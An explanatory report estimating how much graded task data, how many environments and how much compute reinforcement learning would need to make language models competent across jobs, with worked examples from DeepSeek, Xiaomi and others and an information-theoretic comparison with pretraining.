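# How much task data and how many environments reinforcement learning would need for broad job competence

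## How reinforcement learning uses tasks, and what the estimates count

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI companies apply it to language models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The early tasks were mostly maths and coding problems, but companies now also have models practise office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records or searching a law firm's files. Pretraining used text that already existed, whereas someone has to create most of the graded office tasks. If models learn jobs by practising graded tasks, how much practice material would they need to do most jobs?

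Published estimates use different units. *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates roughly ten thousand years of human task time, while others count environments, tasks, hours of expert labour or dollars. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, which sells training environments, so they gain if the answer is large. Knowing what happens to a single task during training helps in comparing these estimates.

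### One training step

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a spreadsheet task. The model works in a simulated copy of Excel. Its prompt is to turn a raw dataset into a pivot table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the finished table with a reference solution.

Most open models train with a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times from the same starting point. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the number of rollouts per task is the group size. The attempts differ because the model picks its words and actions partly at random. Suppose the group size is eight and three of the resulting tables match the reference. The grader scores those three 1 and the other five 0, so the average is 0.375. GRPO subtracts that average from each score and divides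 by the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.48. Each success gets a value of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. The optimiser then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, and the updated model goes on to the next batch of tasks.

Real runs repeat this thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper describing the Chinese company DeepSeek's first widely used reasoning model, reports that an initial version, R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. This came to 1.6 epochs, or passes through the whole set of training tasks, so each question received about 26 rollouts on average.

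The estimates depend a good deal on group size, the number of rollouts per problem, and sources disagree about it. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) uses 64 and attributes that number to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's own paper gives 16. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) describes 8 or 16 as usual and 64 as a setting for hard tasks such as writing low-level code for graphics chips. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) gives a range from a few to hundreds. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoCompute Playbook* that the best group size grows with the compute budget, so no single value is right for every case.

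### Tasks that give no signal

GRPO learns from differences in score within a group. If all eight pivot tables are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the average and the rewards contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with pass-or-fail grading, the update from one task scales with √(k(G − k))/G, where G is the group size and k is the number of successes. For eight rollouts, that factor is 0.5 when four succeed and 0.33 when one does.

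The same paper gives the chance that a group of G rollouts is unanimous, meaning that all succeed or all fail, as pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ for a model that solves the task with probability p. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight will be unanimous, and therefore useless, about two times in three. With 64 rollouts the chance drops to about 4%. Hard tasks are therefore usable, but each one needs more compute.

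The waste can be large. On a set of 215,608 maths problems with recorded solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for a group size of eight. Chen and colleagues trained an open model, GLM-5, on coding tasks that were too easy for it. On average 55% of the problems had a perfect success rate, the average reward stayed flat, and the hardware that updates the weights was idle 74% of the time. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a smaller experiment that isolated the effect by training only on 190 maths problems on which 512 attempts by a small model all scored the same. The learning signal vanished, and the remaining update came mainly from a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version.

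Builders therefore aim for tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. One suggested dropping a task once the model passes it around 70% of the time. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody, chief executive of Mercor, a data company that sells environments, gave a narrower ideal of one or two successes in 16.

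Published training recipes set different limits on the pass rates of the tasks they keep. *Orchard* (2026), an open framework for training agents, tries each task eight times and keeps those with a pass rate above zero and up to 50%. *Rufus-Air* (2026) has an upper limit of 80%. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) requires at least one success in 100 attempts for its general office-style tasks. *Orchard* also requires at least one success, but its smaller number of attempts excludes more hard tasks. If a model solves a task in 5% of attempts, a test of eight attempts will exclude the task about two thirds of the time, while a test of 100 will almost always keep it.

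Whether a task is useful depends on the model as well as the task. In the *Rufus-Air* run, as the model improved, problems that had been too hard to give any signal moved into the productive band, and easy problems dropped out of it. A library of a million tasks therefore holds fewer than a million useful tasks for any one model, and more of them will be too easy for a stronger successor. Small counts can also mislead. Patel and AJ note that one reasoning stage for Alibaba's Qwen model used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, but its builders wanted pairs that were new to the model, spread over many subdomains, and as hard as possible without exceeding its abilities. Finding them took a lot of filtering and compute.

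These limits are specific to current methods. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) recovers some signal from groups where every attempt gets the same result by comparing the attempts in other ways, such as the quality of the reasoning when all the answers are correct. If such techniques spread, a wider range of task difficulty would be usable, and the same stock of tasks would provide more training signal.

### Environments and tasks

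In the spreadsheet example, someone has to build both an environment and a task. The environment is the software setting, made up of the tools and files, the simulated Excel, and the rules for what each action does. The task is one assignment inside it, made up of a prompt and a grader. A single simulated application may hold hundreds of tasks, according to Barber and Denain, whereas a coding environment often holds just one, because it is easy to load a different snapshot of a codebase for each bug.

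The industry uses "task" and "environment" loosely. Foody counts the tasks as part of the environment, along with "worlds" (the emails, slides and documents of an imagined project) and "apps" (the cloned software). DeepSeek built 1,827 environments for its general tasks, containing 4,417 tasks, an average of between two and three each. *DeepSeek-V3.2* also mentions tens of thousands of coding environments, but its headline count of about 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks leaves them out. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes training its coding agent in about 120,000 environments, and its table of training data lists the same number of coding tasks.

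This makes forecasts of the number of environments hard to check. Barnett and colleagues expect the field to move to "thousands of diverse environments". By the coding convention, Xiaomi far exceeded that number with a single kind of work. If an environment means a distinct synthetic setting with its own data and tools, DeepSeek's 1,827 environments barely reach it.

### Six quantities for one task

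Writers estimate how much training material is necessary using at least six quantities, and they switch between them. Some estimates count environments or tasks. Others count task-hours, the time a skilled human would need to do every training task once, or building hours, the time human experts spend making the tasks, graders and environments. Estimates also count the tokens the model produces in its rollouts (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) and the compute, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

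A harder assignment in the same spreadsheet clone is reconciling a company's accounts, which might take an accountant four hours. The table shows how one training run with a group size of 64 uses this assignment.

| Quantity | For this one task | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 1/200 of one | Assumes that the clone holds 200 tasks |
| Tasks | 1 | |
| Task-hours | 4 | Assumed |
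| Building hours | 10 | Foody's example of a task, in Sequoia Capital; leaves out the work of building the clone |
| Rollout tokens | 32 million | 500,000 tokens × 64 rollouts, from Erdil and colleagues |
| Compute | about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | Assumes a model with 37 billion active parameters |

The compute figure uses a rule of thumb that generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six more. Active parameters are the ones the model uses to process a given token, and DeepSeek's recent models have 37 billion of them. The rule leaves out the extra compute needed to process very long transcripts, so the true figure would be higher.

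Erdil and colleagues price the 32 million tokens at $480. They assume that a company reuses each task five times across research and production runs, which brings the total to 160 million tokens and $2,400. Foody reports a run on 1,800 tasks that used about $500,000 of compute, or roughly $280 a task. The $480 and $280 figures are of the same order of magnitude, but both come from sellers of environments, who can use high compute costs to justify high task prices.

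The figure of 500,000 tokens is more doubtful. Erdil and colleagues reached it in August 2025 by taking transcripts of around 100,000 tokens on frontier tasks and extrapolating a fivefold increase over the following year. The open-model runs that Chen and colleagues described in June 2026 had maximum lengths of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

Suppose instead that the accounts task takes 100,000 tokens per rollout and that the trainer follows DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with 16 rollouts and 1.6 epochs. The total would be about 2.6 million tokens, compared with Erdil and colleagues' 160 million. The task would still take an accountant four hours to do and an expert ten hours to build, but the compute differs by a factor of about sixty. Anyone estimating the number of task-hours from a compute budget has to choose a point in that range.

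The time spent building a task also differs from its task-hours, the time a human takes to complete it. Ten hours of building produced four task-hours here, but some of the tasks Mercor sells take a human up to a month to complete. Automation can also push the human building time per task towards zero. DeepSeek had an AI agent write its 1,827 general environments along with their tasks and graders, and Xiaomi's automated pipeline set up coding environments with a 70% success rate. A figure in task-hours therefore doesn't directly indicate how many experts someone must hire.

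### Two kinds of year

Large totals usually appear in years, which can mean either labour-years or calendar years. A labour-year is 2,000 working hours, roughly what a full-time employee works in a year. A calendar year of task time is 8,760 hours, counting every hour of the day and night, or about 4.4 labour-years.

Mechanize's figures convert task time into calendar years of 8,760 hours rather than working years of 2,000. Barnett and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 was trained on roughly 600,000 maths problems that would each take a person five minutes, and they call this about six years of continuous human effort. The total is 50,000 hours, which is 5.7 calendar years or 25 working years. The count of problems is doubtful, because *DeepSeek-R1* reports about 600,000 reasoning samples for a separate, supervised stage of training, and the step count for R1-Zero implies only some 208,000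 distinct questions. The choice of year also affects the larger estimate, since ten thousand calendar years of task time are nearly 44,000 working years.

### What "broad job competence" could mean

These quantities all measure inputs. The output, a model competent across the economy's jobs, also has no agreed definition, and the amount of practice needed depends on the definition used.

One way to define broad job competence is by counting tasks. O*NET, a US government database, lists occupations and the tasks each involves, and a model could qualify once it does most of those tasks to a professional standard. This kind of definition gives builders a finite list to cover. The closest existing test is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that it has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, that many of the tasks take several hours, and that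 experts choose between the model's work and a human professional's.

A stricter standard would require a model to do the whole job. A model might do every task listed for an occupation and still fail this standard. In its founding announcement, Mechanize aimed to capture "the full scope of what people do at their jobs", including coordination with others, interruptions and long projects without clear criteria for success. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* reports that the founders want agents that can handle any computer-based job. When Foody asks people what share of their job tasks involves dealing with other people, most answer 60 or 70%, and Foody guesses that about 1% of AI evaluations test this. These figures are impressions, not measurements, but a gap near that size would mean that lists of separate tasks leave out much of the work.

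Competence could also mean the ability to learn a new job quickly. Barnett and colleagues use this sense when they describe models that adapt to entirely new tasks after a few examples, as GPT-3 did with text in 2020. Under this definition, developers don't need to build training tasks for every occupation. They need tasks varied enough that a model can learn an unfamiliar job from a short introduction, as a capable new employee does. How much variety that takes depends on transfer, which is improvement on tasks outside the training set.

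## Estimates worked out from training compute

The best-known estimate of how much practice material reinforcement learning needs is based on an assumed amount of training compute. In June 2025, Barnett and colleagues estimated that a company would get through about 10,000 years of task time if it used as much compute on reinforcement learning as frontier developers then used on pretraining. They scaled this figure up from DeepSeek-R1, one of the few reasoning models whose developer had described its training in any detail.

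### From DeepSeek-R1 to 10,000 years

The calculation runs as follows:

1. R1 trained on 600,000 maths problems, which at five minutes each make about six calendar years of task time.
2. The reinforcement learning stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
3. A run on the scale of frontier pretraining would use about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much.
4. If developers keep R1's group size and number of epochs, a thousand times the compute gets through a thousand times the task time, which is about 6,000 years.

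Barnett and colleagues then round up to 10,000 years, which they think is probably the right order of magnitude. They admit they have little data on whether future runs will use larger groups or more epochs.

The same reasoning can be written as a formula:

task-hours = compute / (FLOP per token × tokens per task-hour × group size × epochs)

Tokens per task-hour is the number of tokens one rollout uses on work that would take a person an hour. Multiplying the four terms in the denominator gives the compute used on one task-hour over the whole run.

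Barnett and colleagues don't list values for those four terms, but an earlier calculation, the source of the 6 × 10²³ figure, does. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, which Erdil wrote for Epoch AI soon after the model's release in January 2025, assumes 8,000 training steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 rollouts per question and 4,000 tokens per rollout, or 2.1 trillion tokens in total. Each token takes eight operations for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters. The 524 million rollouts, spread over 600,000 problems, come to about 870 per problem, or 14 epochs with groups of 64. Using 4,000 tokens on a five-minute problem works out to 48,000 tokens per task-hour.

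The table changes one factor at a time by a factor of ten, starting from 6,000 calendar years.

| Factor | Value behind the estimate | A tenfold change | Calendar years of task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A budget ten times larger | 60,000 |
| FLOP per token | 3 × 10¹¹ | A model with 370 billion active parameters | 600 |
| Tokens per task-hour | 48,000 | 40,000 tokens on a five-minute problem | 600 |
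| Group size | 64 | About 6 rollouts per group | 60,000 |
| Epochs | 14 | 1.4 passes through the tasks | 60,000 |

The effects of these changes multiply, so if a developer cut both the group size and the number of epochs tenfold, the same budget would use 600,000 years of task time.

### A budget is not a requirement

The formula doesn't account for how well the model performs. It gives the task time that a compute budget would cover at a chosen rate of repetition, and a developer can choose a different rate. A company could use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on R1's original problems by repeating each one a thousand times as often, though the model would probably learn little from most of the repeats.

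The method also gives a larger answer whenever companies become richer or chips become cheaper, even if jobs such as accountancy and law are no harder to learn. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts the growth of frontier training compute at about fourfold a year. At that pace the budget would have grown about eightfold between June 2025 and the end of 2026, and the same calculation would now give about 46,000 years.

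By the end of their essay, Barnett and colleagues make the stronger claim that robust performance across tasks requires tens of thousands of years of task experience. They support it by analogy with GPT-3, which became a generalist when its developers scaled up its training text. Three weeks earlier, in *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) had argued that models trained by reinforcement learning are narrow because they lack rich and varied data. They called for far more environments, of higher quality, but didn't say how many more. The figure first appeared with the budget calculation, which was published by a company that sells environments.

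Still, a budget gives some indication of demand. If companies spend that much on reinforcement learning, and repeating old tasks brings diminishing returns, they will want new tasks in roughly these quantities. OpenAI's published curves for its o1 model, which Epoch AI reproduces, show scores on a maths competition rising steadily each time training compute is multiplied, which gives companies a reason to keep spending. But the curves plot scores against compute, not the number of distinct tasks, and they cover maths, which is very different from most jobs.

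Some models have also improved with very little reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning stage of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰ FLOP, over 90 steps with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. The model's benchmark scores were impressive. Microsoft had first trained it on worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, so much of its ability came from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. The example shows that performance tracks reinforcement learning compute only loosely, but a frontier developer, with no stronger model to copy, might need more.

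### The 600,000 problems

The figure of 600,000 matches the supervised stage of R1's training, in which the model learned to copy finished solutions. According to the supplement to the journal version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek had a partly trained model answer each reasoning prompt several times and kept the correct answers. This gave about 600,000 samples, several of which may share one problem. Only about 395,000 of the samples are maths, and most of the others are code.

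The supplement lists far fewer prompts for reinforcement learning: 26,000 in maths, 17,000 in coding, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The accompanying text adds 8,000 bug fixes to the 17,000 coding problems, so the total is either 80,000 or 88,000. R1, unlike the initial version R1-Zero, also trained on 66,000 general prompts such as writing and role-play, and the text lists another 12,000 that test for harmful answers.

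These counts of 80,000 to 88,000 questions don't fit R1-Zero's training schedule, which implies 208,000. With so few questions, the run would have made about four passes through them, not the 1.6 that *DeepSeek-R1* reports. Either way, Barnett and colleagues' figure is too high by a factor of between 3 and 7.5.

The figure of five minutes per problem is a guess. DeepSeek's maths problems range from regional contests to international Olympiads, and its bug-fixing tasks come from real issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many of these would take a skilled person much longer, though a multiple-choice biology question might take less.

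### The compute

The figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP is also too high. DeepSeek's original paper didn't give the number of questions per step or the group size, so Erdil borrowed both from an earlier DeepSeek paper and flagged them as the biggest uncertainty in his estimate. The later version of the paper gives settings that work out to 512 rollouts per step, where Erdil had assumed 65,536. Over 10,400 steps, at Erdil's 4,000 tokens per rollout, R1-Zero generated about 21 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the original estimate. The true average length was probably somewhat above 4,000 tokens, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length after step 8,200 and the responses became much longer.

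The hardware gives a second check. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI converted the GPU-hours of another model, Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, by assuming that each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and does useful arithmetic at 30% of that speed (30% utilisation). The same conversion gives R1-Zero about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The original figure looks impossible even at full utilisation, because at the top speed Epoch AI assumed for an H800, 1.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, the whole run could have performed at most 5.5 × 10²³ operations.

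The token count gives about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and the GPU-hours give about 1.1 × 10²³, some 17 times as much. If responses were longer than assumed, that would close part of the gap. Poor utilisation probably explains most of the rest, since chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for the longest rollouts in a batch to finish. If the token count is right, R1-Zero ran at only 1–2% of the chips' top speed, below even the 5% that Erdil had dismissed as unrealistically low.

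### The estimate with corrected inputs

The table reruns the calculation for a budget of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, keeping the five minutes per problem.

| Number of prompts | How the compute is measured | Calendar years of task time |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000, from Barnett and colleagues | Erdil's estimate | 5,700 |
| 80,000–88,000 reasoning prompts | R1-Zero's GPU-hours | 4,200–4,600 |
| 146,000–166,000 reasoning and general prompts | GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together | 5,400–6,200 |
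| 208,000, from steps and epochs | R1-Zero's GPU-hours | 10,900 |
| 80,000–88,000 reasoning prompts | R1-Zero's tokens | 72,000–80,000 |
| 208,000, from steps and epochs | R1-Zero's tokens | 188,000 |

Using GPU-hours gives an estimate of about 4,000 to 11,000 years, close to Barnett and colleagues' original estimate. Their two main errors nearly cancel, since counting too many problems raised their estimate and overstating the total compute of R1's reinforcement learning lowered it.

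GPU-hours are a better measure than tokens here because the estimate assumes a company that spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and that money buys chip time. A pretraining run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30% utilisation takes about 560 million GPU-hours, or $1.1 billion at DeepSeek's own figure of $2 an hour. R1-Zero cost $202,000 at the same rate, so the larger budget would pay for about 5,500 such runs. The token-based results assume that engineers have made reinforcement learning use its chips as efficiently as pretraining does. The same money would then buy many more rollouts and could use up many more tasks.

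However, the agreement with 10,000 years shouldn't inspire much confidence. If DeepSeek's problems would take a person half an hour on average, the range based on GPU-hours becomes 25,000 to 65,000 years. The calculation also assumes a future model the size of R1. For a model with ten times as many active parameters, the same compute would cover a tenth as much task time.

### Ten thousand years and *GTA V*

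Ten thousand calendar years is 87.6 million task-hours, or about 44,000 labour-years. Barnett and colleagues compare this total with three large software projects, Windows Server 2008, the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and the operating system Red Hat Linux 7.1, and put each at around 10,000 years of human effort. They give no source for these figures. The comparison probably mixes units, because the software industry normally counts effort in working years. If the project figures are in working years, each project took about 20 million hours, and the training set would match four or five of them instead of one.

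The task-hours in this comparison count the work set for the model. People would only have to build the tasks, and Barnett and colleagues hope to avoid much of that work by having models rebuild software that already exists. Unlike the hours spent on a single product, the 87.6 million task-hours would be divided among about a billion separate problems, at five minutes each.

### What developers have published since

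Developers of open models now publish more about their training tasks, though they rarely give human completion times. DeepSeek-V3.2's 85,000 tasks and the 120,000 coding environments in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* are among the largest published counts. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 software engineering environments built from real bug reports and fixes in nine programming languages. Smaller projects have used far fewer tasks. *AgentOmnia* (2026) trained its agents on 5,000 reinforcement learning tasks, after a supervised stage with 53,000 samples. For its stage on general tool use, *Rufus-Air* began with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments, but kept only about 2,000 tasks after removing those that were broken, too easy or too hard.

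The next table converts these counts into calendar years of task time, assuming a task takes a person either one hour or a full working day.

| Training set | Tasks | At one hour each | At eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash, coding | 120,000 | 14 years | 110 years |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85,000 | 10 years | 78 years |
| GLM-5, software engineering | 10,000 | 1 year | 9 years |
| AgentOmnia | 5,000 | 7 months | 5 years |
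| Rufus-Air, general tool use | 2,000 | 3 months | 2 years |

Even at a generous eight hours per task, the largest of these sets amounts to about a hundredth of 10,000 years. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have far more tasks, but they don't publish counts. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that put its compute for reinforcement learning roughly level with pretraining. If the chart was accurate, xAI had reached the kind of budget that Barnett and colleagues had considered a month earlier. It would then have either gathered thousands of years of task time or repeated its tasks far more often than their estimate assumes.

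DeepSeek, which doesn't sell environments, has since offered some support for the view that training material is the bottleneck. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a standard training procedure with no new algorithms, and credits essentially all of the model's gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked sets of synthetic tasks and environments. Automated pipelines produced them, so creating a large number of tasks doesn't necessarily require much human labour.

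Rollouts have become much longer. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account. It covers two models, one with 42 billion active parameters and one with 15 billion. Each training step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and a rollout averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, around thirty times Erdil's figure for R1-Zero. Coding makes up 68% of the tasks, visual design 13% and general tool use 12%, and the rest covers cybersecurity and following long contexts. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger model and $0.9 million for the smaller one. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software development tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during this training.

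Longer rollouts don't necessarily change the estimate, because the tasks have become longer too. A rollout of 130,000 tokens matches R1-Zero's 48,000 tokens per task-hour if the task would take a person about two hours and 40 minutes. Harder work may take more tokens per task-hour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* guesses that tasks at the limit of a model's abilities take more than a million output tokens per attempt. At R1-Zero's ratio, a million tokens would correspond to about 21 hours of human work. If the attempt replaced only two hours of work, a given budget would cover about a tenth as much task time.

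The number of rollouts per task has settled closer to the 16 that R1 actually used than to the 64 in Erdil's calculation. Nvidia also uses 16, with a batch size of 8,192, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). If that batch size counts rollouts, each step covers 512 tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an earlier Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Super, was trained on 1.2 million rollouts across 21 environment configurations. At 16 rollouts per task, that would be 75,000 draws from the task set.

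Xiaomi's costs allow a new estimate that doesn't depend on R1. *MiMo-V2.6* includes a timeline of 30 training steps, which would use about 47,000 prompts. The $1.1 billion budget is about 420 times the $2.6 million Xiaomi spent on the larger model. If compute costs the same in both cases and every prompt is new, the larger budget would pay for about 20 million tasks. These come to roughly 9,000 calendar years at four hours each, or 2,300 at one hour each. The figures would be higher if the $2.6 million covered more than 30 steps, and lower if the run repeated its prompts. Xiaomi also discards groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, so a run uses more tasks than its batches contain.

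## How the volume compares with pretraining text

Barnett and colleagues' analogy with GPT-3 is based partly on size. They estimate that people would need tens of thousands of years to write GPT-3's training text, which makes pretraining text and reinforcement learning tasks look similar in volume. The two look far less similar when measured in bits of information, because a model learns something from every token of text but may get only a single pass-or-fail result from an attempt that runs to a million tokens.

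### Typing time

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words. A person typing nonstop at 40 words a minute would take about 94 million hours, or 10,700 years, to produce that much text. Barnett and colleagues' figure of "tens of thousands of years" fits a slower pace of writing or counting in years of full-time work.

Recent models have trained on around a hundred times as much text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, the larger of its two models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the first open model from the company Reflection, reports 23.8 trillion, of which 13.7 trillion are unique. The table compares these totals with two figures for reinforcement learning.

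| Training material | Size | Human hours | Calendar years | Labour-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's text | 300 billion tokens | 94 million | 10,700 | 47,000 |
| Beam's text | 23.8 trillion tokens | 7.4 billion | 850,000 | 3.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's text | 33 trillion tokens | 10.3 billion | 1.2 million | 5.2 million |
| The 10,000-year estimate | About a billion five-minute tasks | 88 million | 10,000 | 44,000 |
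| MiMo-V2-Flash's coding tasks, at eight hours each | 120,000 tasks | 960,000 | 110 | 480 |

The match with the 10,000-year estimate therefore depends on using GPT-3, a model from 2020, as the standard. Matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text in hours would take more than a million years of task time. GPT-3 is still a reasonable precedent for finding the point where a model starts to generalise, but nobody has shown that reinforcement learning has such a point, or that it would come after the same number of hours.

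Typing time also leaves out most of the work that goes into a text. A 6,000-word research paper takes two and a half hours to type, though the research may have taken a year. A task-hour, by contrast, includes the reading, thinking and checking. If the average text took ten times as long to produce as to type, GPT-3's corpus would represent 107,000 calendar years.

The bigger difference is that the pretraining text already existed, while there is no ready-made stock of graded office work. Developers mostly had to collect and filter what people had written for other reasons. At $20 an hour, typing out GPT-3's corpus would cost $1.9 billion, and typing out DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would cost about $206 billion. Barnett and colleagues point out that pretraining would be impractical if developers had to write the corpus by hand.

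Human hours also don't show how much practice a model needs. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's corpus is 165,000 times as large. Because the gap is so wide, the time an accountant spends in training is a very poor guide to how many task-hours would make a model a competent accountant.

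### Bits per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared pretraining and reinforcement learning by how much information each gives a model. His essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, appeared on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's site in October 2025. It measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

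In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and then sees the correct one. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most a model can learn from a single token. Once it knows how common each token is, the maximum falls to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can predict the next token fairly well from context, which lowers the maximum to about 3 bits.

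Ord checks the last figure against GPT-4, which was trained on about 10¹³ tokens and has roughly 10¹² parameters that take up 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage. That also gives 3 bits per token. The check is loose because storage space isn't the same as learned information, and Ord was surprised by how well the numbers matched.

In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grader, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical attempt for early reasoning models and uses the million-token guess for the hardest tasks. Dividing 3 bits per token by one bit per attempt gives the ratios below. They also cover two models whose average attempt lengths are known or estimated.

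| Attempts | Tokens per attempt | Most bits per token | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 4,000 | 0.00025 | 12,000 times |
| Early reasoning models | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| MiMo-V2.6 | 130,000 | 0.000008 | 390,000 times |
| Tasks at the limit of current abilities | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 3 million times |

Ord gives a rounded range of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The ratios in the table are a third higher when measured per FLOP, because the model has to generate each token before training on it. Month-long tasks would widen the gap further.

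An attempt provides the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. For a pass rate p, the average information is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The first term is the chance of a success multiplied by the information in a success, and the second is the same product for a failure. At a pass rate of 50%, either result carries one bit, so the average is one bit. At 5%, a success carries 4.3 bits but happens only once in 20 attempts, and a failure carries 0.07 bits because the model was expected to fail, so the average is 0.29 bits. At 1% or 99%, the average is 0.08 bits. The slope of H(p) is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is positive below 50% and negative above it, so H(p) peaks at exactly 50%, where GRPO's updates are also strongest.

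The formula also shows why reinforcement learning has to come after pretraining. In another essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines an untrained model completing the phrase "The sky is". Suppose it gives "blue" a probability of one in 100,000. Pretraining shows the model the right word, which provides 16.6 bits of information. Reinforcement learning would almost always show it only that its guess was wrong, and would provide an average of about 0.0002 bits per guess.

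GPT-3's text provides far more bits than 10,000 years of tasks, although the two appear to match in volume. With 16 attempts at each of about a billion five-minute tasks, one pass through the set would provide at most 17 billion bits. GPT-3's text provides about 900 billion at 3 bits per token, some 50 times as much. If each task took an hour instead, there would be a twelfth as many tasks, and the text would provide about 640 times as many bits as the tasks. More attempts per task would narrow the gap but would take more compute.

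### Depth without breadth

Reinforcement learning has nevertheless produced large gains. Ord's essay suggests that this is because a small amount of information may be enough to make a model very good at the tasks it practises, while leaving it little better at anything else. DeepMind's Atari agents, for example, reached superhuman scores, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another, and its Go agent couldn't play noughts and crosses.

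Pretraining text, by contrast, covered thousands of other subjects for every one that developers cared about, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. A new model's gains on one test therefore tended to come with gains in areas nobody had tested, and users found abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that surprised even OpenAI. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes over. On that view, developers would have to build tasks for each field they want a model to work in, so the total number of tasks needed would grow with the number of occupations. Measuring how much training in one field improves performance in others tests this more directly than counting bits.

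Developers' training methods are at least consistent with the idea. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate expert models for areas such as maths, coding and agent work, each with its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then merges them through on-policy distillation, in which a single model generates text and learns to match the experts' predictions. DeepSeek may have other reasons for training the experts separately, such as letting several teams work at once. Distillation also reduces the information problem, because the combined model gets a signal on every token and only the experts have to learn from sparse grades.

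### When a few bits are enough

Ord concedes that the argument gives an upper limit on how much a model could learn and doesn't measure how much it does learn. Graders can also give partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters.

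*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) bases an objection on that last concession. It argues that most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any given task, so the useful updates get lost among the rest, while the single bit from a pass-or-fail grade is about the task. The essay claims that training a model to predict its own successful attempts token by token works less well than reinforcement learning, even though both use the same attempts and prediction provides far more bits. It gives no data for this comparison.

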